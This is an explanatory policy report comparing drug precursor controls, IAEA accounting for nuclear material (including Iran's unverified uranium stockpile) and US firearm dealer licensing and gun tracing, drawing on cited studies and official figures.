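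The laws covered the wrong producers if the aim was to reduce drug use. People who buy cold tablets a few packets at a time tend to run small laboratories. Large producers obtain precursors in bulk, so pharmacy limits hardly affect them. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) cites estimates by Freylejer and Orr that imports made up roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the American market before the controls. Domestic laboratories would then have supplied the other 40 to 60 per cent, so a 25 per cent cut in their output would have removed only 10 to 15 per cent of total supply. Mexican producers didn't need to expand very much to replace it.

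Freylejer and Orr estimate that the controls raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. Imports then took a larger share of the market, which cancelled 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase that users would otherwise have faced. In the previous section's formula, the share not replaced was therefore roughly 0.17 to 0.38. They find that prices still rose by 30 to 55 per cent, depending on distance from the border. Dobkin and colleagues find no price increase, but both studies find that imports undid much of the laws' effect.

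Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. Discoveries of laboratories fell by another 50 to 77 per cent, depending on the study, while the price of methamphetamine didn't change. Pharmacy limits can still be worthwhile, because home laboratories leave toxic waste, and Dobkin and colleagues count the reduction in their number as a success in itself. A state that adopts such a limit to protect neighbours and children from contaminated houses may well succeed, though it will also inconvenience people who take pseudoephedrine for a blocked nose.

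### Results from 37 interventions

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence on precursor controls. They searched 13 databases, screened 11,289 results and kept 26 studies that met a minimum standard of design. The studies covered 37 interventions, of which the reviewers classed 14 as effective and 23 as ineffective. The interventions differed too much to estimate an average effect across them, so the reviewers compared them case by case.

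Sorting their results by type of intervention reveals a pattern:

| Type of intervention | Number studied | Effective | Share effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for wholesale trade | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Rules for retail sale | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| Closure of a company | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The table makes the retail rules look somewhat more effective than they were, since several of those classed as effective reduced the number of laboratories but not drug use. It also counts the 1995 closures and the August 1995 law as separate successes. Even so, the evidence fits the earlier advice to place a control as far up the supply chain as possible.

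The second closure was in 2007, when Mexican authorities moved against a pharmaceutical company they accused of importing pseudoephedrine without permission. They seized more than $200 million in cash. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas. Mexico had already noticed that it was importing more pseudoephedrine than its lawful manufacturers needed, and in November 2005 it began cutting imports to match that need. After that, treatment admissions fell by around 12 per cent for about a year. The advantage of an import ceiling like this is that officials only have to work out how much the lawful market needs, not which orders are dishonest.

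Giommoni and colleagues give three reasons why interventions failed.

Some rules covered chemicals that drug makers weren't using. A 2005 rule on mixtures containing acetic anhydride, a chemical needed to make heroin, had no measurable effect, probably because heroin makers rarely used mixtures. The reviewers point out that the rule may still have closed off a fallback. That is a fair defence but almost impossible to test, because a rule that prevents a switch to mixtures can produce the same data as one that does nothing. The 1988 act, by contrast, covered pure acetic anhydride. After it took effect in 1989, the price of heroin in the United States rose by 93 per cent and its purity fell by 40 per cent.

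Other rules, such as the American pharmacy limits, reached only small producers. Australia is a partial exception. Changes in retail rules there coincided with changes in treatment admissions, which suggests that small laboratories supplied more of the market. However, the direction of those changes was inconsistent. In Queensland, detections of laboratories rose once 90 per cent of pharmacies had joined a shared electronic record of pseudoephedrine sales. Police practice changed over the same period, so the rise may partly reflect better detection.

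The remaining controls failed because traffickers found another source. After Canada tightened its rules in 2003, methamphetamine in the United States became purer for a time, apparently because Mexican producers replaced the lost supply. In the Czech Republic, where many people made the drug on a small scale, a 2009 rule reduced neither arrests nor non-fatal poisonings. Traffickers bought precursors in neighbouring countries with weaker rules. According to *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, organised crime groups and foreign nationals also became more involved. The Czech rule may therefore have left the market about the same size but under the control of more dangerous people.

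How long an effect lasts seems to depend on how easily producers can change their methods. Giommoni and colleagues put the disruptions to methamphetamine at four months to two years, although a few of the studies they include report longer ones. For heroin, the effects of the 1988 act lasted two to five years. The most durable effect was on cocaine. In 2006 the United States restricted sodium permanganate, which had become a substitute for a chemical that the 1988 act already covered. The price of cocaine doubled, the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32 per cent, and neither supply nor use had recovered much when the studies ended five to eight years later. The reviewers think that producers of plant-based drugs have fewer options than methamphetamine makers, who can switch chemicals and move their laboratories.

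### Doubts about the time-series studies

The heroin and cocaine results are remarkable, and almost all of them come from one group of researchers. James Cunningham led 12 of the 26 studies in the review, including the only one on heroin and two of the three on cocaine. His group used interrupted time series analysis. The researchers fit a statistical model to the normal pattern of, say, monthly hospital admissions, including seasonal swings and the tendency of one month to resemble the next. They then test whether the level shifted when a new rule took effect.

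The method can show that something changed at about the right time, but it can't rule out another cause that arose in the same month. Most of the group's studies reduce this problem by comparing the targeted drug with others. Giommoni still found several weaknesses across the twelve studies. Cunningham's group sometimes assumed too readily when a rule should start to have an effect, and it gave too little attention to other explanations for sudden changes in the market. Similar rules also had quite different effects in the group's results, and governments applied the rules in different ways.

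Some price data also fit poorly. One quarterly series for the price of a pure gram of methamphetamine rose from $219 to $250 over nine months in 1989, roughly in line with the hospital studies. But it didn't rise at all in 1995, when Dobkin and Nicosia found a tripling, and it rose by barely 10 per cent, for a single quarter, after the rules tightened again in late 1997. A quarterly average can blur a four-month spike but is unlikely to hide it completely. Most American price data come from police purchases, which aren't meant to be a representative sample. The falls in purity and hospital admissions are therefore better established than the exact rise in price.

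Giommoni and colleagues propose a stronger test of the cocaine result: checking whether other importing countries also saw higher prices and lower purity in the same years. Cocaine everywhere comes from South America, so these changes should have appeared if the American restriction disrupted production there. Until someone carries out this test, it would be unwise to design another control on the assumption that a single listing can suppress a market for eight years.

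The evidence has other gaps. About three-quarters of the studies come from the United States, and 23 of the 26 deal with methamphetamine, while none covers fentanyl. The latest intervention studied dates from 2010, before designer precursors became common. None of the studies looks closely at how strictly officials enforced the rules, so they don't show whether extra money would be better spent on a longer list or on more inspectors.

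### The fentanyl supply shock

Deaths from fentanyl and similar opioids in the United States rose more than 25-fold in 15 years and peaked at about 76,000 in 2023. They began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues argued that a sudden shortage could account for much of the decline. Their explanation would make precursor control one of the most successful drug policies on record.

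Researchers used several kinds of data because nobody directly measures the supply of an illegal drug. American Reddit users wrote about a fentanyl "drought" much more often in mid-to-late 2023. The purity of seized fentanyl fell from about 25 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent by the end of 2024, and the number of seizures fell even though police still gave fentanyl high priority. Each source has faults, but Reddit users and police laboratories are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

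Overdose deaths in Canada fell at around the same time as those in the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, and there were fewer signs of precursors arriving from China. Canada has different health services and policing, so a change in American treatment policy can't easily explain the Canadian decline. Illegal producers in Mexico and western Canada both use precursors from Asia, so a shortage there would affect both the United States and Canada. There is a precedent in Australia, where a heroin shortage in the early 2000s led to a 60 per cent fall in opioid overdose deaths, according to PsyPost.

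The argument is also somewhat more credible because Harold Pollack and Peter Reuter co-wrote the *Science* paper. Giommoni cites a 2014 article by the two men as an example of scepticism about enforcement against drug supply.

The claim about China is weaker than the claim about a shortage. *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, published in Filter, quotes the paper as saying the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Publicity for the paper went further. *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, where Vangelov and Reuter work, called precursor restrictions a "key factor". Showing that they were would require evidence about which Chinese suppliers stopped selling, when, and whether a new rule or an official warning made them stop. Conflict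 within the Mexican cartels could also have reduced the supply without any change in precursor control.

*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, is the most detailed reply. It examined whether deaths had followed purity in each region, both as purity rose and as it fell. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the DEA's national figure for the purity of fentanyl powder doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent. Over the same period, the monthly death rate fell by 45 per cent in the Midwest, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 15 per cent in the South, and rose by 9 per cent in the West. It should have risen in all four regions if purity were the main cause of deaths. Over the following year, purity fell to 11.2 per cent and death rates fell by 44 to 49 per cent in all four regions.

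The timing of the decline in deaths weakens Vangelov and colleagues' argument. In three regions, deaths had already fallen substantially while purity was still near its peak, so something other than falling purity must have started the decline there.

Dasgupta and colleagues also tested whether purity and deaths might be correlated only because both were falling over time. They compared overdose deaths with inflation and consumer sentiment, neither of which can plausibly change the strength of a drug. The correlations were 0.63 and −0.73, both stronger than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported for purity. Both changed sign once the researchers adjusted for trends over time, as one would expect if they were spurious.

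Their criticism of the purity data affects both sides' arguments. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA temporarily told its staff to concentrate on wholesale samples of 800 grams or more, which tend to be purer than what users buy. If that makes the national series a poor guide to street fentanyl, it can't prove or disprove a supply shock, since its failure to match regional deaths may be due to the measurements. The regional tests also rest on only 15 months of rising purity and 12 of falling purity, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably, though they did find a statistically significant link in the Northeast and Midwest while purity was falling.

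Another study, *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, suggests a smaller role for supply. It uses the share of drug seizures that contained fentanyl, which fell by 5.6 percentage points between winter 2022 and autumn 2024. Each one-point drop was associated with 0.018 fewer deaths per 100,000 people a month. Multiplying the two gives about 0.10, or roughly 9 per cent of the total fall of 1.1 deaths per 100,000. This probably underestimates the effect of a supply shock, because seizure reports still count diluted fentanyl as fentanyl. The decline also began on the East Coast and moved west, which does not fit a single international shortage well unless stocks or trafficking routes differed by region.

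Other explanations concern users rather than suppliers. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* points to fewer people using drugs and to a market already saturated with fentanyl, which left few new users to reach. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the drug war, accepts that a temporary shortage may have contributed but objects to single-cause explanations. In *Beyond the "fentanyl drought"*, the International Network of People who Use Drugs (INPUD) disputes that reducing supply is a straightforward way to make drug markets safer.

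A shortage probably contributed to the decline from late 2023 onwards, when users' reports, seizures and purity all indicate one. It is much less likely to have started the decline, and it is still only a plausible guess that Chinese precursor controls played a role. If the methamphetamine market is any guide, producers will adapt. Northwestern University's *Breaking news on the front of drug overdose deaths* reports that by mid-2025 overdose deaths were rising again in 19 states, most of them in the western half of the country. However, *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* gives partial figures for the whole of 2025 that put opioid deaths at about 40,000, down from 53,772 in 2024.

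Regular regional data on price and purity would help settle the argument more than another national correlation would. Midgette and Reuter complain that the federal government does little to collect systematic data on drug markets, and they want it to restore researchers' access to STRIDE. A government may never find out whether a precursor control worked if it doesn't arrange for such data before the control starts.

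## Accounting for fissile material

Drug regulators rarely know how much of a precursor each lawful firm holds, but operators of nuclear plants record their plutonium and enriched uranium in grams, and IAEA inspectors check those records against the material. This works well at plants that a government has declared and lets inspectors visit. The serious failures have occurred at plants that governments kept secret and, since June 2025, in Iran, where inspectors have lost track of enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs.

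### Why enrichment and reprocessing are the narrow points

Many countries mine uranium, but nobody can make a bomb from it as it comes out of the ground. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variety of the atom) that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons programmes aim for about 90 per cent. Raising this share, called enrichment, is difficult because uranium's isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A plant has to separate them by their slight difference in weight, usually with thousands of centrifuges.

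Plutonium barely exists in nature. Reactors produce it as they run, and it stays in the spent fuel along with waste so radioactive that workers can handle it only from behind thick shielding. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium from that waste.

A government that wants fissile material for a weapon therefore has to run an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or get the material from someone who has. More than 400 power reactors operate in about 30 countries, but only a dozen or so countries enrich uranium, and fewer reprocess fuel on a large scale. Both processes have civil uses. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons material, so a country with a lawful enrichment plant has already done much of the work needed to produce it.

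Drug controls work best near the top of the supply chain, but full nuclear accounting starts further down. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, though governments must report certain exports and imports before that stage. Inspectors can wait until then because natural uranium is bulky and has to go through another plant before anyone can use it in a weapon.

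### Significant quantities and detection times

To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses during manufacture. For highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more), the significant quantity is 25 kg, counting only the uranium-235. At 60 per cent enrichment, about 42 kg of uranium contains that amount.

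The IAEA also estimates how long a government would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming everything else was ready. Its goals for how quickly to detect a diversion roughly follow these times.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
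| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

An advisory group proposed the first values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The values fall short for the materials that matter most, separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. A government that has either could finish the conversion in three weeks or less, while inspectors aim to notice within a month. It would also need time to move the material and assemble a weapon, which the estimates leave out, but inspectors may still have little or no time to raise the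 alarm before a weapon exists.

### How inspectors check the account

In a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear activities, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant, ideally as soon as it decides to build one.
2. The IAEA uses the design to divide the plant into material balance areas. These are zones where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and can determine the stock inside when necessary.
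3. The operator measures and records each transfer, along with changes inside the area, such as plutonium produced in a reactor. A national authority collects the records and reports to the IAEA.
4. The operator takes a physical inventory, usually once a year, by counting and measuring everything in the area.
5. Inspectors compare the records with the reports, count items, and measure some of them with scales and radiation detectors. They send small samples to laboratories, including the IAEA's own at Seibersdorf in Austria.
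6. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.
7. Each year the IAEA states what it can conclude about each country.

An ephedrine wholesaler and its government usually have different interests, but the operator of an enrichment plant may be acting on its government's orders. The IAEA therefore can't rely on national officials to report a plant that diverts material. One way it checks for diversion is to match each recorded shipment with the recipient's record. A false entry for a transfer between countries would show up as a mismatch unless officials in both countries falsified their records.

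How well the accounting works depends on the form of the material. Fuel assemblies are individually identifiable, so an inspector can count them and see that one is missing. An official could do the same for AI chips with a registry. Powders, gases and liquids come in bulk, so an inspector can only measure them, with some error.

### The material balance

For each area and period, the operator calculates how much material is unaccounted for:

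material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 780 kg and ends with 515 kg. That leaves 500 + 800 − 780 − 515 = 5 kg unaccounted for. Material sticks to pipes and filters, and every measurement is slightly wrong, so this difference is seldom exactly zero and can be negative, even when nothing has been stolen. Inspectors ask whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain.

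In a very large plant, measurement error can account for a large amount of missing material. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho was planned to handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. At that scale, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and inspectors accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they would raise the alarm when more than about 132 kg appeared to be missing. Taking 8 kg would trigger the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

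More frequent balances help inspectors detect a sudden loss. A month's throughput is about 667 kg, so a 1 per cent error is 6.7 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors could detect with 95 per cent probability falls to about 22 kg. Frequent balances help less against what the IAEA calls protracted diversion, the removal of small amounts over a long period. Random errors partly cancel out over a year, but the errors from a scale that always reads slightly low add up. Halving the uncertainty to 0.5 per cent would still leave a yearly error of five significant quantities, so accounting alone can't protect a plant of this size.

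### What seals and cameras add

Containment means the walls, containers and other structures that make it hard to move material unnoticed. Surveillance means watching the material, in person or with recording devices. They address the problem of the 8-tonne plant because a camera or radiation detector at an exit can reveal a removal far too small to affect the yearly balance.

Seals save inspectors work. If an inspector has measured the contents of a container and sealed it, an intact seal usually means that nobody has to measure them again. Some seals contain electronics that log every opening and let inspectors check them remotely. Other devices count spent fuel as it leaves a reactor. The IAEA calls this unbroken record of where verified material is "continuity of knowledge".

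A broken seal doesn't prove theft, since a worker may have damaged it by accident. Inspectors measure the material again to find out whether any is missing. Where remeasuring would be difficult, they normally use two independent devices so that the record continues if one fails. But if they can't get back into the plant, they can't re-establish the record, however good the earlier measurements were.

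### What it costs

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 countries and made more than 3,000 verification visits and other field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its regular budget for this work has been roughly €150 million a year in the 2020s, or about €115,000 per location.

Safeguards cost the IAEA little, mainly because there are few places to check. Operators and national authorities also do most of the measuring and bookkeeping, which the IAEA's budget doesn't cover, and seals and cameras replace many visits. If a nuclear explosion in a city did €1 trillion of damage (an invented figure that excludes the value of lives lost), safeguards would pay for themselves by reducing the yearly chance of one by about 1 in 6,700.

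The budget may nevertheless be too small. In a leaflet from about 2021, the IAEA acknowledges that funding for safeguards hasn't kept pace with demand. Coverage also varies, because countries with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most inspection procedures. Some still use the original version of this protocol, and the IAEA (2025) reported that it could no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for them.

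### Secret plants and the Khan network

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site where the IAEA was already checking declared material. The IAEA's accounts did not reveal the programme because they covered only declared material. In the terms used for drug controls, Iraq had substituted an unregulated source for a regulated one.

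The IAEA responded with a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which governments report on mines, research and equipment, and let inspectors into more places. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and test the cloths for traces of nuclear material, which can reveal undeclared past work. By about 2021 the protocol was in force in 136 countries.

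Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed that a country could also buy the means to build a secret plant. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, and he took centrifuge designs to Pakistan's weapons programme. From the late 1980s his network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It used middlemen in Dubai and workshops in several countries, including one in Malaysia that made thousands of parts.

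In October 2003 officials stopped the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Intelligence agencies had uncovered the network by following people and shipments. Material accounting would have been unlikely to find it, because the network mostly sold machines and designs, and material accounts don't list centrifuges that contain no uranium. Export controls are supposed to cover this trade, but many more firms can make precision parts than can make fissile material, and the network had its parts made in places officials weren't watching.

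### Theft and trafficking

Countries also report losses, thefts and seizures to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. It recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Nearly 8 per cent of them (359) probably involved trafficking or malicious use, 68 per cent probably didn't, and the motive was unclear in 24 per cent. The IAEA (2025) counted 147 incidents in 2024, of which three were probably linked to trafficking or malicious use.

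These totals overstate the danger of a bomb made from stolen material, because they cover all radioactive material, including medical and industrial sources that can't be made into a nuclear weapon. Known seizures of weapons-usable material have been much smaller than the IAEA's "significant quantity". One of the largest, in Prague in December 1994, involved about 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly a tenth of that amount. However, the database contains only what governments noticed and chose to report.

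Thefts reported to the IAEA help show where protection is weak. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993. More than half took place during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70 per cent. Material in transit lacks the walls, cameras and staff that protect it in a facility, and the receiver may not notice it is missing until the delivery is late.

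### Iran's enriched uranium

Iran shows that the accounting can be very precise but depends entirely on access. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that 440.9 kg and estimated the rest from operating records.

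At 60 per cent enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports a similar estimate from the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, who said the uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs. He added that this didn't mean Iran had a weapon, and Iran denies wanting one.

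Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw its staff. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, and the IAEA reminded Iran that it aimed to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month (IAEA 2025). An agreement in September allowed some visits to undamaged sites, but Iran cancelled it in November. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026.

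By June 2026 inspectors had returned only to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. For Iran's other nuclear sites they relied largely on satellite images, which showed regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images couldn't show whether the uranium was still inside.

In September the IAEA's 35-nation board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). A restricted IAEA report of 13 November still gave no location for the 440.9 kg, or for another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium (The Business Times, 2026, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Grossi wrote that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", which is different from finding that Iran has diverted the material.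 He had said in June that most people believed it was still near Isfahan.

Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started, and still didn't know its exact location in November 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). The IAEA has lost track of both the uranium and the centrifuges that a secret plant would need. It doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has because Iran has kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

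The two sides disagree about who must act first. The United States, Britain, France and Germany insist that no country can suspend a safeguards agreement on its own. Iran, Russia and China declared at the IAEA board's November meeting that full inspections can resume only after the attacks and threats end, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Whether or not that is true, a government that expects an attack has a reason to hide material it would otherwise declare. War can also interrupt verification in a country that cooperates. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, praised Ukraine's cooperation but regretted that the IAEA had again been unable to conclude that all nuclear material there remained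 in peaceful use.

Even before the attacks, accounting hadn't stopped Iran from accumulating the uranium. The non-proliferation treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, and the 2015 agreement that limited Iran to 3.67 per cent had broken down. Inspectors could therefore accurately measure a growing stock of near-weapons-grade material but had no power to reduce it.

### How much of the record belongs to material control

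In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. Five of the nine had tested a weapon before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. No country is known to have built a bomb from material it secretly removed from IAEA inspection.

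That record is consistent with effective accounting, but also with governments having little wish to cheat. Japan has more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, about 1,000 significant quantities, and the skills to make weapons from it. Its restraint is probably explained better by its alliance with the United States, its politics and the likely reaction of its neighbours than by a shortage of material. South Korea and Taiwan ended weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. For governments like these, inspection mainly lets other countries check that a promise is being kept, which gives those countries less reason to build weapons themselves.

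Accounting matters more for a government that does want a bomb, because it stops that government from quietly using its declared plants, which would be the easiest route. The government must build secret plants instead, which takes longer and gives intelligence agencies something to find. Iraq and Libya both tried this, and neither produced a bomb. The effect is real but hard to measure, because nobody can observe the programmes that governments never started. The IAEA describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable".

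Accounting can detect a violation, but stopping it also requires a response. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium declaration didn't match their samples, the kind of discrepancy accounting is meant to reveal. A decade of negotiation followed, which produced an eight-year freeze on plutonium production. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

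Terrorist groups are the strongest reason to control fissile material. Alliances and treaties don't bind them, threats of retaliation may not deter them, and they can't realistically build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. They would have to steal or buy the material, so securing and accounting for it blocks almost their only route to a weapon. Most of that protection comes from each country's own guards and plant security, which the IAEA advises on but doesn't run.

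## Licensing firearm dealers and tracing what they sell

Nuclear inspectors check the same material year after year, but federal records on an American gun usually stop at its first retail sale. The licensed dealer who makes that sale checks the buyer and records their name. If police later recover the gun, they can normally trace it to that buyer, but they have no comparable way to find later owners. Most people who commit crimes with guns didn't get them from a dealer.

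### From the shop counter to the trace

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issues the licences and refuses very few applicants. According to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*, its investigators completed 8,562 inspections of applicants that year. They approved 6,347 and denied 14, and the rest withdrew or gave up. Some of those who withdrew may have expected a refusal, but licensing probably still does little to select honest dealers. It is mainly useful because it gives ATF premises to inspect and a licence it can revoke.

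To buy a gun from a dealer, a customer fills in ATF's Form 4473, giving a name, an address and answers about felony convictions and other matters. The customer must also state whether they are the real buyer, and a false answer is a federal crime. The dealer checks the customer's ID and contacts the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System, which approves, denies or delays the sale. If the FBI hasn't decided after three business days, federal law lets the dealer go ahead. The man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015 had bought his pistol after such a delay. Anyone designing a similar check has to decide whether a request that gets no answer is treated as approved or denied.

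The dealer keeps the form and logs the gun's serial number, source and buyer. The FBI must delete the buyer's details within 24 hours of approving a sale, so the dealer's files are usually the only lasting record of the buyer that federal law requires.

A trace uses these files in reverse:

1. Police send the gun's make, model and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center.
2. The centre asks the maker or importer which wholesaler or dealer received the gun.
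3. Any wholesaler in between names the shop it supplied.
4. The shop looks up the serial number and gives the centre the buyer's name.

Dealers who close for good must send their records to the centre, which then does the last step of a trace itself. ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) puts the collection at about 1.3 billion images. Staff can't search the images by name, because Congress has banned a federal registry of gun owners. The system is slow by design, but it mostly works. ATF received 654,879 trace requests in fiscal 2025 and traced 477,401 guns to a purchaser, about 73 for every 100 requests.

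In May 2026 ATF proposed letting dealers destroy most sales records after 20 or 30 years, and destroying closed dealers' records 20 or 30 years after receiving them. It argues that old records are costly to keep and less useful, because an old gun has often changed hands. Records more than 20 years old accounted for 27 per cent of successful traces in fiscal 2014 and 11 per cent in fiscal 2025, but that 11 per cent still came to about 51,000 guns. Parsons (2026) makes this objection in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, published on a website run by Everytown, a gun-control group. She adds that only four years earlier ATF had cited cheap electronic storage and the long life of guns as reasons for permanent records. Based on the 2024 figures, a 30-year limit would preserve about two-fifths of the traces that a 20-year limit would put at risk.

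### How often ATF inspects a dealer

ATF had 127,739 active licensees in fiscal 2025, of which 49,984 were collectors and 77,755 were businesses, mostly dealers, pawnbrokers and gun makers. It had 722 investigators, one for every 108 businesses, who also inspected explosives firms. They carried out 8,472 firearm compliance inspections, a rate of about one per business every nine years. The IAEA, by comparison, makes more than two visits or other field checks a year for each location it covers.

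A comparison with ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) and ATF's inspection results for that year shows that supervision has thinned since the year before.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 857 | 722 | −16% |
| Compliance inspections | 9,696 | 8,472 | −13% |
| Inspections that found no violations | 5,207 | 4,604 | −12% |
| Recommendations to revoke a licence | 195 | 83 | −57% |

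The Smoking Gun's *Trump's ATF Boasts of Wins After Shift in Priorities* reports that inspectors found violations in 44 per cent of 2025 inspections. That figure appears to include 881 businesses that surrendered their licences or closed. Without them, the share is about 34 per cent. The most common violation, with 40,763 instances, was failing to keep an accurate and timely log of guns received and sold. Many of these are surely clerical errors, but such errors can make a trace fail as easily as deliberate false entries can.

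In June 2021 the Biden administration announced that dealers who wilfully broke the law would lose their licences, and revocations rose from fewer than 50 that year to 181 in 2023, according to Salon's *How Trump reversed Biden's crackdown on gun trafficking* (2026). The Trump administration repealed the policy and invited dealers who had lost their licences to reapply. National murder figures are a poor test of either policy because murders fell both before and after the repeal, for many reasons, and trafficked guns can take up to about three years to turn up in crimes. A better test would be whether making a dealer's inspections stricter or laxer affects how many of its newly sold guns police later recover.

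### A few dealers and most of the traces

ATF could make up for its small staff by concentrating on the dealers that most need inspecting, if it knew which they were. The White House (2000) reports that in 1998, 1.2 per cent of licensed retail dealers and pawnbrokers (1,020 of 83,272) had sold 57.4 per cent of the guns that police traced to dealers active that year. Each of the 1,020 had at least ten traced guns. Hausman, writing in a trade magazine, adds that about 330 dealers with 25 or more traces accounted for some 40 per cent of all traces, while 86 per cent of dealers had none. If the number of high-trace dealers were still about 1,000, ATF could visit each of them every year with 12 per cent of its current inspections.

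Large shops will have more traced guns even if they are careful. Suppose one shop sells 5,000 guns and police later trace 50 of them, while another sells 200 and police trace 10. The first has five times as many traces, but a gun from the second is five times as likely to be traced. A regulator looking for careless dealers should start with the second shop. A regulator who wants to reduce the total number of crime guns may still do better by improving practice at the first.

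*Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that 10 per cent of the state's dealers had sold 95 per cent of its traced crime guns. The concentration was much smaller, but still present, after adjusting for each dealer's share of all sales. The 1998 figures weren't adjusted for sales volume, so they can't show that 1 per cent of dealers were corrupt or even negligent.

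Other traits help identify risky shops. *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* followed handguns sold in California from 1996 to 2021. It found that a gun was more likely to end up in a crime if a larger share of the dealer's earlier customers had failed the background check, or if more of the dealer's sales in the previous year had already become crime guns. A high rate of failed checks probably means that more people barred from owning guns shop there, and some of them may come back with a friend who can pass. It doesn't mean that the dealer broke the rules, since the dealer refused the buyers who failed.

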